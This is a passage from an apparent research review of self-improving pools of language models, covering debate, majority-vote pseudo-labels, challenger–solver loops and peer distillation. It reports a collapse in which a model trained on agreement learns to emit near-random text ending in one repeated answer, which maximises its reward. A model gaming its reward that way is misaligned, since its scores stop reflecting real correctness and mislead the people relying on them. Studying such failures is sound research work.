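In the last two rows, three generators trained on separate data sets surprisingly scored lower than three copies of one trained model with all four base models, by a wide margin with GPT-3.5 and slightly with the others. This suggests that separate data sets are not valuable in themselves. The full method's advantage in the first round therefore comes from the critics, which learn from examples of wrong answers turning into right ones. For Phi-3, this advantage is only two points, less than one standard error of the difference.

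The argument for keeping members different depends on the later rounds, where the single model declined and the pool did not. But the two also differ in other ways. The pool has six sets of weights instead of one, and it trains some models specifically to correct errors, while the single model is trained on everything mixed together. A pool with three copies each of one trained generator and one trained critic would have separate roles but no differences within a role. Running it for five rounds would show whether separate roles or differences within a role prolong the improvement.

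### Whether the members stay different

Diversity has no single agreed measure, and Subramaniam and colleagues use four. The first is the share of members whose final answer differs from the consensus. The second compares answers that agree with the consensus, to detect different wording or reasoning behind the same result. A separate language model converts these answers into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The third is how low a probability one critic assigns to the text of the others. The fourth compares the probabilities that a separate model, Gemma 2, assigns to the members' answers.

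In the pool with separate roles, diversity rose over the five rounds on the third measure and held roughly steady on the others. In the single-model version, it dropped sharply. The steady share of dissenting answers is more impressive than it looks, because members should agree more often as they become more accurate. The rise on the third measure is harder to interpret, because a critic that grows narrower and more fixed in its own style will also assign lower probability to other critics' text, whether or not that text contains anything useful.

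Differences introduced through sampling or prompting helped less. Raising the sampling temperature of the single trained model to 2, which makes its word choices more random, did not bring it up to the level of the pool. Giving each copy of Llama 3 a name and a role description in the prompt did not reach that level either. It scored 50.8 on MATH, slightly below the plain debate at 51.6. Random variation and labels evidently don't replace the differences that training builds into the weights. Subramaniam and colleagues also find that diversity and accuracy rise together over the rounds, but two quantities that both increase over time will correlate even if neither affects the other.

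In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*, Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025) have ten models judge one another's answers. The models are versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained further on a different kind of text. For each of 1,000 instructions per round, two models write competing answers and the other eight score them out of ten. A judge's score counts for more if the judge has won many of its own contests. After each round, all ten models train on all the resulting pairs of answers, raising the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one.

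Over eight rounds the members' answers became more alike by the embedding measure of diversity, which fell from 0.178 to 0.142. In the same experiment, a single model that judged its own answers went from 0.129 to 0.134, so the pool lost most of its original lead in variety. Diversity ratings given directly by a language model rose slightly instead, from 6.12 to 6.42 out of ten. Jiang and colleagues concede that the loss of diversity means the improvement "may not be infinite". They also show that variety at the start matters, since ten different members outperformed ten copies of the best one by an average of 18.5% on three tasks.

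The best member's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.3% on GSM8K and from 59.9% to 66.2% on medical exam questions, but only from 19.9% to 21.2% on the hardest MATH problems. Members' reputations correlated only weakly with their measured performance (0.21 on average), which matters because the duels use no answer key or separate reward model. Outside information comes from the supplied instructions and the final selection, in which Jiang and colleagues use labelled validation questions to pick the best of 80 trained versions (ten members after each of eight rounds). This selection conveys up to 6.3 bits per task.

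### Members that train on their own text

Models in a pool can train on separate data without having different roles. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models from different developers answer one after another, each reading the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the pool's joint answer. Each model trains on its own answers, and its peers affect only how strongly it trains on them.

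To set that strength, the method asks how much a member's answer y(i) to question x helps to predict the joint answer:

r(i) = log p(y(N) | x, y(i)) − log p(y(N) | x),

where p is the probability that the member itself assigns. The training weight is then 1/(1 + exp(r(i)/τ)), with τ = 3. An answer that does nothing to predict the joint answer has r = 0 and gets a weight of 0.5. An answer with r = 3 gets 0.27. The last member trains on the joint answer at full weight. The order changes at random from one pass through the questions to the next, so the members take turns at being last.

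The less a member's own answer fits the joint answer, the more weight the formula of Feng, Zhang and colleagues gives it in training. They explain that a member already in line with the pool should change little and that one out of line needs more correction, but training on an answer makes that answer more probable. Suppose that m1 answers first with 225, m3 follows with 420, and m2 ends with the correct answer, 595. The solution from m3 contains the right numbers of rubies and emeralds, so it helps to predict the final answer better than m1's does. The member m1 would then train harder on 225 than m3 on 420, and neither would move towards 595, because only m2 trains on the correct solution. The improvement is more likely to come from the full weight on joint answers than from the weighting of the rest, and a run with the weights reversed could settle the matter.

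Members became more accurate when answering alone. Averaged over the three models, accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points on systems of equations, 2.2 on MATH problems with whole-number answers and 4.3 on simple word problems. The best result was for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, which rose from 51.0% to 58.7% on the word problems. The worst was for Gemma 2, which gained 0.9 points on the same problems, less than the variation of about three points between repeated runs. Training on majority-vote answers gained less in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

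The gains levelled off over five passes. On the word problems, Llama's score went from 51.2 to 52.6, 56.0, 60.1 and then 58.7. Feng, Zhang and colleagues connect this with a version of the generation–verification gap. They sample several answers from one member, have any member pick the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and measure how much this raises the first member's accuracy. The largest of these gaps shrank by 26 to 40% in total, because the peers have less to add as each member learns from them.

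This study is stricter than most about excluding outside signals. The training uses no labels, and the results come from the fifth pass even where an earlier one was better. But the models train on the unlabelled questions of the same benchmarks that later test them. The rival methods with answer keys trained on questions from a different collection, so their smaller gains don't show that peers help more than correct answers. After training, the best member beats the original pool's majority vote on every benchmark, but this doesn't show that it absorbed the pool's strengths, because it also beat that vote before training, with 32.6% against 25.8% on MATH.

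### Questions and verdicts from the pool itself

In all of these experiments people supply the questions. Zhuang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *AGORA*, hand over that task as well. One group of models in their pool writes mathematics problems and another group solves them. A program sets the difficulty d by the rule

d(t+1) = d(t) + 0.05 × (V(t) − V(target)),

where V(t) is the share of recent problems that the pool solved. The target stays slightly above the pool's own recent average. Problems therefore get harder only while the pool is outpacing its recent past.

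Problems that the models write themselves have no answer key, so the other models in the pool check the reasoning in every solution. A solution counts as correct only if all of them approve it. If four checkers each independently approve 90% of sound solutions and 30% of flawed ones, this rule accepts 66% of the sound solutions and fewer than 1% of the flawed ones. The pool loses a third of its good solutions, but the training text is nearly free of flawed ones. At the other extreme, if all four checkers missed the same flaws, 30% of the flawed solutions would still pass, the same as with a single checker.

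Members also vote on which of two approved solutions reasons better. The votes feed TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft developed for ranking online game players. The three best past solutions go into the prompt as examples, and once 1,024 good solutions have accumulated, the members train on them. Zhuang and colleagues worry that a pool judging only itself may adopt standards unrelated to real quality, so they periodically calibrate it against an external validation set.

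The reported gains are the largest in this group of experiments. The table gives each member's average over four benchmarks, alongside the result from DART, the best of six self-improvement methods that Zhuang and colleagues applied to each model separately.

| Member | Before | Best single-model method | After *AGORA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4, 1 billion weights | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
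| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

Even Gemma, the strongest member, gained almost nine points, so the loop did more than pass Gemma's ability on to the others. The other three members could get most of their gains without peers. The single-model method achieved about four-fifths of the loop's improvement for BitCPM4 and about two-thirds for Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini, but only a little over two-fifths for Gemma.

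When Zhuang and colleagues removed the unanimous check, the members' average fell from 54.8 to 37.8. They describe this as nearly the starting level, but it is below the 41.5 that the same four members averaged before any training. On MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the version without the check also scored below the starting average, at 44.3 compared with 54.0. When the members' weights were left unchanged and they only saw good examples in their prompts, the average was still 45.5. The external calibration seems to matter much less, since removing it lowered the score by 1.5 points. That is encouraging for a pool without outside help, although a longer run would better test whether standards slowly drift.

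The run reached a plateau on MATH500. Progress resumed after the pool began relying more on its best-rated members' solutions, which Zhuang and colleagues call a strategic shift toward learning from elite peers. The recovery suggests that a stalled pool may still contain useful knowledge that its procedure fails to spread. However, this evidence comes from one curve, and a run continued from the same point without the shift would show whether the shift caused the recovery. Moving all members towards the best ones also works against preserving their differences.

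Zhuang and colleagues credit diversity because a mixed pool gained 21.7 points on MATH500, while a pool of models with about 4 billion weights each gained 19.8. But the second pool contained models from three developers, so it was uniform only in size. The mixed pool also started with weaker members, which had more to gain and stronger peers to learn from.

Another comparison tries to supply the control that the previous experiments lacked. Isolated models attempted each problem 32 times and trained on their own reasoning when a strict majority of the attempts agreed. Models in the pool did better, and by a wider margin on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. This is evidence that peers contribute something, but the comparison can't separate the effect of their solutions from that of their checks, because the isolated models had neither. Both groups started from the problems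 in MATH500, which was also one of the tests.

All of these numbers warrant caution because the paper's reporting is incomplete and inconsistent. Zhuang and colleagues say that the pool has four models but list five, and they don't name the validation set. One of their equations has every member learn from a common store of approved solutions, while another has each member learn only from its own, and only if its rating is above average. The two designs are opposites when it comes to diversity. The results fit the common store better, because under the other rule a weak member such as BitCPM4 would rarely train. The scores on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, are also puzzling. Zhuang and colleagues describe testing with one answer per problem, which can only give multiples of 3.3%, but their table contains values such as 3.0, 3.8 and 10.2.

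### Comments from a peer

In the remaining design, each member writes its own text and a peer influences the teacher. Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) call this On-Policy Co-Distillation in *Be My Tutor*. They use two versions of Qwen3-8B as students, each strong in a different field, and want each to improve in both fields without losing its speciality.

The two students take turns as learner and tutor. The learner writes eight answers to a question, and the tutor comments on each one without giving the solution away. The learner then trains on its eight answers by self-distillation. The teacher's extra information is the tutor's comment and one of the learner's own correct answers, if it produced any. The roles swap after a fixed number of steps, and a round ends when each student has had one turn as learner.

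In one example, a physics specialist works on the heat capacity of a gas and treats molecular vibration like ordinary movement or rotation. The tutor, which is stronger in chemistry, comments that the vibrational part has to be worked out separately from the measured value, and the physics specialist then finds the right answer. The question was in physics, so a tutor can help even in a field where it is weaker overall than the learner.

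Comments can also mislead. Byeon and colleagues therefore test both students on labelled questions before each round and compute a gap for each student i:

Δ(i) = Σ (s*(d) − s(i, d)) / s*(d), with the sum over both fields d,

where s(i, d) is the student's score in field d and s*(d) is the better of the two students' scores there. A student may act as tutor only if its gap is at most 0.2. Take one student with scores of 100 and 70 in the two fields and another with 70 and 100. The better score in each field is 100. The first student's gap is 0/100 + 30/100 = 0.3, the second's is 30/100 + 0/100 = 0.3, and neither may comment. Both continue with plain self-distillation for that round.

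So the gate blocks comments in both directions between two students who seem to have the most to teach each other. Byeon and colleagues argue that a student who scores 100 in a field already writes better answers there than a tutor who scores 70 could suggest. But that tutor would score 100 in the field where the student is weak, and the gate blocks its comments there too.

To defend this strictness, they separately measured how often students who had not yet been jointly trained changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the tutor's comment was added to the prompt. This happened to 6.53% of correct answers with tutors that the gate would exclude and 2.77% with tutors it would admit. The gap was smaller but still present in the excluded tutors' stronger field, where the rates were 5.12% and 3.56%. The measure doesn't include wrong answers that the comments corrected, so an excluded tutor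 might still help on balance. In a trial with the physics and chemistry specialists, comments without any gate improved both students in both fields, though less than comments with it.

Byeon and colleagues tested three pairs of specialists on science questions. Each student trained for 100 steps on questions from both fields. The table shows how each specialist's performance in its own field changed, compared with two kinds of solo training: the same self-distillation without comments, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

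| Pair | Specialist's own field | Start | Solo self-distillation | Solo reinforcement learning | With peer comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials–physics | Materials | 65.1 | 62.2 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| Materials–physics | Physics | 51.6 | 51.9 | 53.9 | 54.3 |
| Chemistry–materials | Chemistry | 56.3 | 70.9 | 62.0 | 71.3 |
| Chemistry–materials | Materials | 65.1 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Physics–chemistry | Physics | 51.6 | 51.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
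| Physics–chemistry | Chemistry | 56.3 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 70.2 |

After solo self-distillation, three of the six specialists lost some of their original skill, up to five points for materials science. With a peer's comments, all six improved in both their own field and the other one. The physics specialist in the last pair, for example, went from 37.3 to 58.9 in chemistry. Solo reinforcement learning also improved all six in both fields, so a peer is not the only way to avoid losing specialist skill. Averaged over both fields, specialists trained with peer comments scored 0.2 to 6.8 points higher than those trained with solo reinforcement learning.

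The starting scores also suggest how much tutoring took place. If the gate had used them, both students in the materials–physics pair would have passed, with gaps of 0.07 and 0.14. In each of the other pairs, one student had a gap of about 0.33 and would not have been allowed to comment at first. The advantage over solo self-distillation was largest in the pair where both would have passed, at 5.7 and 4.8 points. In the other pairs, it was 4.3 and 2.6 points for the students whose tutor would have passed, and 2.2 and 1.3 points for those whose tutor would not. This reconstruction is approximate, because the gate used separate validation questions and repeated its test before each round, but it supports the view that the comments themselves helped.

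The experiment provides little evidence on whether such tutoring can prolong improvement, because two of the pairs trained for only two rounds and the third for five. It also relies on outside signals at almost every stage. The answer key determines which of a learner's own answers go into the teacher's prompt, and 60 labelled questions determine which models may tutor. Before the loop began, the students learned their specialities from worked solutions that a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, wrote with access to the correct answers. The peer's comment is the only part of the teacher's extra information that the pool produces without an answer key.

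## Experiments that use agreement in place of correct answers

Subramaniam and colleagues used consensus labels to select training text for their generators and critics. Other experiments derive the whole training signal from such labels, on the assumption that the right answer appears more often than any single wrong one. These experiments need neither a reward model nor labelled questions, so they come closest to a pool of models that improves without an outside signal. But most collect votes from repeated samples of one model, which is equivalent to a pool of identical models.

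### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on a benchmark's questions without their answers and then tests it on the same questions. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and a program takes the most frequent final answer as the label. Half of the solutions are used for training. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the rewarded solutions more probable relative to the others. The updated model writes the solutions that determine the labels in the next step, so the labels can improve as the model does.

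Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Llama 3.1 8B gained an average of 8.2 points across four benchmarks, and Qwen3-8B gained 10.8. The trained models also beat the majority vote of the models they started from, in one case by more than 20 points, which they could not have done by only learning to give the original majority answer every time.

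Labels on hard questions are often wrong, and Zuo and colleagues attribute the gains on those questions to what they call lucky hits. Suppose that ten solutions to the gem problem give 420 twice, the correct answer of 595 once, and seven other numbers once each. The label is then 420, which is wrong, but the seven other numbers are also wrong and still get a 0, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. On AIME 2024, the initial labels were right for 37% of the questions, and the rewards were right for 92% of the solutions. But the model's accuracy was only 12.9%, so giving every solution a 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the gem example, training strengthens 420, the only rewarded answer, at the expense of 595. The improvement more likely comes from the questions with correct labels.

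Some of the improvement may not be mathematical. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B initially solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500, compared with 36.3% of those of middle difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them, and its answers averaged 624 tokens. The original model could probably solve many of these problems already but lost marks by writing for too long or not stating a clear final answer. The gain was 16.8 points on the hardest problems, where tidier answers help less, compared with 45.4 on the easiest.

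### Early gains followed by collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied almost the same rule to much larger sets of questions and tested the model on different questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,000 problems from MATH, on 919 older AIME problems, or on DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems. Accuracy on three separate competitions roughly doubled before it peaked. When the model trained on MATH or AIME, the peak was about as high as with rewards based on the true answers.

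On DAPO, training on agreement at first matched the accuracy of training on true answers, but its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At 16 questions per step, the model had seen 6,400 to 9,600 questions by the peak, roughly a third to a little over half of the collection. Training on true answers continued to improve accuracy after that point. On MATH, the collapse came after more than two passes through the questions.

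When the model collapsed, the reward for agreement jumped and the model's word probabilities moved sharply away from those of the original model. Its outputs became nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the full reward, because when all 32 solutions to a question give the same number, they all match the majority. The reward measures correctness only while the model's answers come from attempts to solve the problem.

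This danger may not have appeared in the experiments of Zuo and colleagues because their benchmarks were small. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off but did not collapse. They suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each question, after which all its solutions earn the same reward and training no longer changes the model. A loop that keeps taking in new questions doesn't have this stopping point.

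Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the fall:

- They stopped training near the peak, which they could locate with 1% of DAPO as labelled test questions. That is an outside signal, though a small one.
- They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. The model then kept improving over several passes and reached about the level of training on all the true answers. Selecting the questions with the strongest majorities worked, and that requires no labels.
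- They took all labels from the original model and never updated them. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was comparable to that with updated labels.

The success of fixed labels weakens the case for a loop. If labels from an improving model were much better, updating them should have produced a higher peak, as the explanation by Zuo and colleagues implies. In this experiment, updating mainly added instability. A pool that trains in rounds falls between the two designs, because it fixes its labels during each round and updates them afterwards. That may slow the collapse, but the updated labels can still carry errors from one round into the next. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reduces collapse by separating the reward from the model currently in training.

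### Models that set their own questions

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, remove the supplied questions as well. They make two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes mathematics problems and a solver that answers them. The solver attempts each problem ten times. If a share p of the attempts gives the most frequent answer, the challenger earns

1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

less a penalty for problems whose wording resembles others in the same batch. A problem on which five of the ten attempts agree therefore earns 1, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The trained challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and a program keeps those on which between three and seven attempts agree. The solver trains on these with the majority answer as the label, and the next round begins.

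| Average mathematics score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The largest of these models had gained 6.5 points at its peak, 5.5 of them in the first round. Huang and colleagues conclude that a larger model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

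They also checked the consensus labels against answers from GPT-4o, on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. The share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. Such a fall was likely because the procedure rewards the challenger for finding questions that the solver answers inconsistently, and a vote is least reliable on those questions. The vote's advantage over individual answers also shrank. If the solver from the previous round labelled each set, as the procedure implies, the labels were more accurate than that solver's individual answers by 31 percentage points in the first round, 16 in the second and 18 in the third.

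In a longer run reported in *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the 4-billion-parameter model declined much further. Under that paper's test settings, its score rose from 46.17 to a peak of 49.10 in round three, then fell to 34.60 by the end of round ten. *R-Diverse* (2026) also reports a fall for this model, from 49.1 to 42.9 by round five. The 8-billion-parameter model declined less. It scored 54.7 after three rounds, according to the *R-Zero* project page, and 53.1 after five in the longer *R-Diverse* run.

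Li and colleagues trace the decline partly to questions that have no correct answer. If the gem problem leaves out the number of diamonds, the solver has to guess, its answers vary, and the lack of agreement makes the question look suitably difficult. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judged 76.5% of the challenger's questions sound in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, it judged only 27.6% sound, so the filter favored flawed questions. This also casts doubt on the earlier 79%, since two models can agree on an answer to a question that has no correct one. To test whether the flaws do harm, Li and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them flawed, and another on the same set with the flaws repaired. The model trained on the flawed set scored 46.54, and the one trained on the repaired set scored 49.91.

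The challenger also wrote repetitive problems that the penalty on similar wording did not catch. By round five, the three most common types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of the training questions. In round ten, the consensus labels, which were the solver's majority answers, were correct on only 2.06% of the sound questions.

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject flawed questions and uses a frozen copy of the base model to detect repeated ones. With R-Quest, the model's best score in the first five rounds was 51.64, its score in round ten was 51.92, and its majority answers were still right on 54.69% of sound questions. Performance no longer declined, but the second five rounds added almost nothing. R-Quest also depends on an outside model, because the solver is trained to recognise flawed questions using examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, which supply a tenth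 of its training data in every round. When Li and colleagues kept only the check for repetition, which needs no stronger model, the run still collapsed in its later rounds.

*R-Diverse* also addresses repetition and reports steady gains over five rounds, to 52.6. Those gains did not carry over well to the comparison by Li and colleagues, where its best score was 49.82, only 0.7 points above R-Zero's. Other successors use more outside input. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the challenger up to five example problems at a time, and *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists methods that take their questions from documents or check answers by running code.

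### Wrong answers that most samples share

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a consensus label can be wrong. The first is chance. Suppose a model would give the correct answer, 595, in 45% of all possible attempts and a wrong answer, 420, in 35%. A vote among ten attempts may still go to 420, but more attempts would correct this. The second is a bias of the majority itself. If the model gives 420 most often, more attempts only make the wrong label more certain. Wang and colleagues find that this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision, so their method limits only the damage from chance variation.

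Training then makes the bias worse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how training rewards a popular wrong answer, whose share of the vote grows over successive rounds until a check with an outside tool overturns it. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore accepts a majority answer as correct only under strict conditions and otherwise uses the vote to rule answers out.

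A pool of different models may have an advantage here. If m3 habitually leaves out the diamonds and the other members don't, their votes expose an error that no number of samples from m3 would reveal. The advantage lasts only while the members' errors differ. Any pool can also collapse, because members rewarded for agreeing can all learn to answer every question with the same number, however different they were at the start. The single-model experiments are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong in a pool, but they don't show how much a mixed pool could gain. The closest evidence on that is still the comparison in *AGORA*, where pool members did better than isolated models that trained on their own majority answers.

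### Learning from peers without choosing an answer

A wrong solution can contain correct steps, and a vote on final answers discards them. In *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to keep these steps by using a form of self-distillation in which the teacher's extra information is other solutions to the same problem, right or wrong.

The model writes four solutions to each problem. Two of them, chosen at random, serve as peers, and the other two as the text on which the student trains. At every point in that text, a frozen copy of the original model assigns probabilities to the next word under four conditions: with the question alone (q0), with peer A's solution added to the prompt (qA), with peer B's (qB), and with a solution to an unrelated problem (qc). The unrelated solution is a control. Any added solution may change the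 model's style, so the method measures each peer's effect on a word v against the control:

dj(v) = log(qj(v)/qc(v)), where j is A or B.

It then subtracts the average effect over all words, weighted by q0, to get a shift δj(v). If both peers shift a word in the same direction, r(v) is the smaller of the two shifts. If they disagree, r(v) is 0. The teacher's target is proportional to q0(v) × exp(r(v)).

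Suppose m1 has just written that the number of emeralds is 2 × 140. The correct next symbol is an equals sign, and a minus sign would start the old mistake of subtracting 35 again. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only three symbols are possible and that the control has no effect, so qc = q0.

| Next symbol | Question alone | With peer A | With peer B | Shift from A | Shift from B | Shift kept | Target |
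|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | 50% | 80% | 70% | +0.79 | +0.47 | +0.47 | 66% |
| − | 40% | 10% | 28% | −1.07 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 26% |
| + | 10% | 10% | 2% | +0.32 | −1.47 | 0 | 8% |

Both peers shift towards the equals sign, and the target uses the smaller shift. The peers disagree about the plus sign, so its shift in the target is zero, and its probability falls from 10% to 8% only because the three probabilities must add up to 100%. Peer A's shift for the plus sign is positive, even though its probability stays at 10%, because the average effect is negative. Averaging the two peers' probabilities would have raised the equals sign's probability further, to 75%.

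Chen and colleagues give a real example from a problem about the numbers from 0 to 127, whose correct answer is 429. At the point where the student states how many binary digits these numbers have, it gives 8 a probability of 79%, but the right number is 7. Both peers reach wrong final answers, but both use 7 digits, and the target gives 7 a probability of 99.8%. When Chen and colleagues forced the student to write 7 and let it continue alone, it reached 429.

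They trained three Qwen3 models on problems without answers. The table shows the average accuracy of single answers on the 90 problems of AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, with 12 attempts at each problem.

| Training method | Outside signal | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.02 | 19.07 | 21.39 |
| Reward for correct answers | Answer key | 11.67 | 21.85 | 23.06 |
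| Reward for majority answers | None | 12.13 | 20.56 | 22.41 |
| Self-distillation from worked solutions | Worked solutions | 12.04 | 24.63 | 33.33 |
| Shared Residual Distillation | None | 16.20 | 45.46 | 54.44 |

Training on unchecked solutions helped surprisingly more than training on correct ones, which may be partly because the baselines were weak. Rewards for correct answers raised the scores by less than three points. Majority rewards lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.9 to 24.2, whereas Zuo and colleagues raised the same model's score from 26.9 to 46.7 by training it on the test questions. The gain over the untrained model is therefore more informative than the lead over the other methods.

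The gain can also fade with further training. All the scores for Shared Residual Distillation come from step 50, which Chen and colleagues chose in advance. By step 100, the 4-billion-parameter model's score had dropped from 45.46 to 31.85, although the 8-billion-parameter model lost less than a point.

### New ability or easier access

The best evidence that the models gained new ability is the share of problems they solve at least once in 12 attempts. If training only made existing correct answers more frequent, this share would change little. It rose from 43% to 73% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 43% to 79% for the 8-billion-parameter model. However, the untrained models might have solved many of these problems with a hundred attempts.

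A comparison with other work suggests that training may have recovered some mathematical ability that the model already had. Qwen3 models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but Chen and colleagues trained and tested them with this thinking mode switched off. *TeachBack* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 46.3% on AIME 2024 and 37.5% on AIME 2025 for the untrained 1.7-billion model, probably because its test settings allowed such reasoning. After Shared Residual Distillation, the same model scored 21.1% and 15.0%. The original weights evidently held far more mathematical ability than the tests without thinking could reveal.

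The 4-billion-parameter model's answers grew from an average of 4,671 tokens to 7,537, which fits this explanation. Longer answers alone are not enough, however, since self-distillation from worked solutions produced an average of 9,562 tokens and a much lower score. Training also lasted only 50 steps of 32 problems each, and only the first 1,024 tokens of each solution counted. That is very little material for learning new mathematics, but it could be enough to change how a model approaches a problem.

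If the gain came mainly from the peers' mathematics, correct peers should help more than incorrect ones. In a test with the 4-billion-parameter model, the score was 39.07 when both peers were correct, 40.83 when one was, and 43.43 when neither was. The three groups used different problems, so incorrect peers aren't necessarily more helpful, but the test gives no sign that the peers' correctness improves the score.

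The agreement rule doesn't explain most of the gain either. Averaging the two peers' probabilities without any rule already brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 35.93. Averaging only the shifts on which the peers agreed in direction gave 37.50, but deleting the same number of shifts at random gave 38.61, so agreement showed no benefit of its own. Taking the smaller shift instead of averaging raised the score from 37.50 to 45.46. A teacher that received only instructions to explore and reconsider, without a solution, lowered the score to 6.57, so the added solutions do contribute something.

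A cap in the training formula makes it doubtful that the model learns what the peers suggest. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) between the target q and the student's probabilities p, but it caps each word's term in the sum at one millionth (and lower still for the 8-billion model). Chen and colleagues took this cap from earlier work, which used it to stop a few stylistic words from dominating. In the gem example, the term for the equals sign is 0.66 × log(0.66/0.50), or about 0.18. That is far above the cap, so a small change in the student's probability for this sign doesn't affect the total. Training can then lower the total only by making the minus and plus signs more probable, so the formula as printed would push m1 away from the correction that both peers support.

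Chen and colleagues don't discuss this consequence, though they note that the cap can make the training loss negative. If the formula works this way in practice, much of the gain may come from moving the model away from direct continuations and towards longer exploration. Without the cap, the model is trained to follow its peers, and scores rise far less, from 11.02 to 12.04, from 19.07 to 22.22 and from 21.39 to 24.72. These gains of one to three points are a safer estimate of how much the models learned from one another's unchecked solutions.

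## Theory of where the gain comes from and where it must stop

Even the cautious estimate of a one-to-three-point gain from training on peers' unchecked solutions needs an explanation, because nobody gave the models correct answers or new facts. Existing models generated all the solutions they trained on.

### Facts that processing cannot add

The main reason for doubt is a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Let X be some fact about the world, such as the year in which a bridge opened. Let D be the data that a model holds and Z anything that someone computes from D. If Z depends on X only through D, then

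I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Now let D be the pool's weights and Z the transcript of a debate. The transcript can't contain more about the bridge than the weights did. Training on the transcript is one more step of processing, so the inequality holds for any number of rounds.

Random guessing doesn't get around this limit. A model that guesses at random will eventually name the right year, but nothing in the pool identifies that guess as correct. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) states that randomness adds information about X only if it is tied to something that correlates with X. A test, a verifier or a reader who points out that the bridge was built later would meet this condition, and the inequality would no longer apply to the pool alone.

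However, the inequality limits the pool as a whole, so each member can still gain. If m1 has the year and m2 has the engineer's name, each can learn the other's fact. At most, this exchange gives every member all the facts that any member had at the start. Reaching that limit requires the pool to identify which member is right, and if m2 and m3 give the same wrong year, a vote will go against m1.

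Computation is the other source of gain. Measured by mutual information, data already contain everything that can be derived from them, however long the derivation, just as axioms contain their theorems. Real models, however, have limited time and memory. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical about self-improvement but accepts that more search can make implicit consequences usable. New empirical input still has to come from observation, intervention or independent verification. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and processing can increase this amount. Its examples are mathematicians, who derive new results from axioms, and AlphaZero, a program that learned strategy by playing board games against itself. However, the rules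 of the game determined whether AlphaZero had won, whereas a pool of models that votes on its own answers has no comparable check.

Generated data must also be at the right difficulty for the learner. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the same measure to loops and concludes that the data can't be so simple that the model has nothing left to learn from it, or so hard that it looks like noise. This gives a theoretical reason for the difficulty rules in *AGORA* and *R-Zero*.

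For facts about the world, then, a closed pool can at best reach the combined knowledge of its members and whatever follows from it. In mathematics, the only limit is what can be proved. The wording of the gem problem already determines the answer, 595, so an answer key adds nothing that can't be derived from the question. A closed pool has no key, so it must derive the answer itself and, more importantly, tell sound derivations from flawed ones.

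### What repeated voting can do

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a pool might draw out what it already holds. Three members answer questions that have two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together that makes

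3p² − 2p³.

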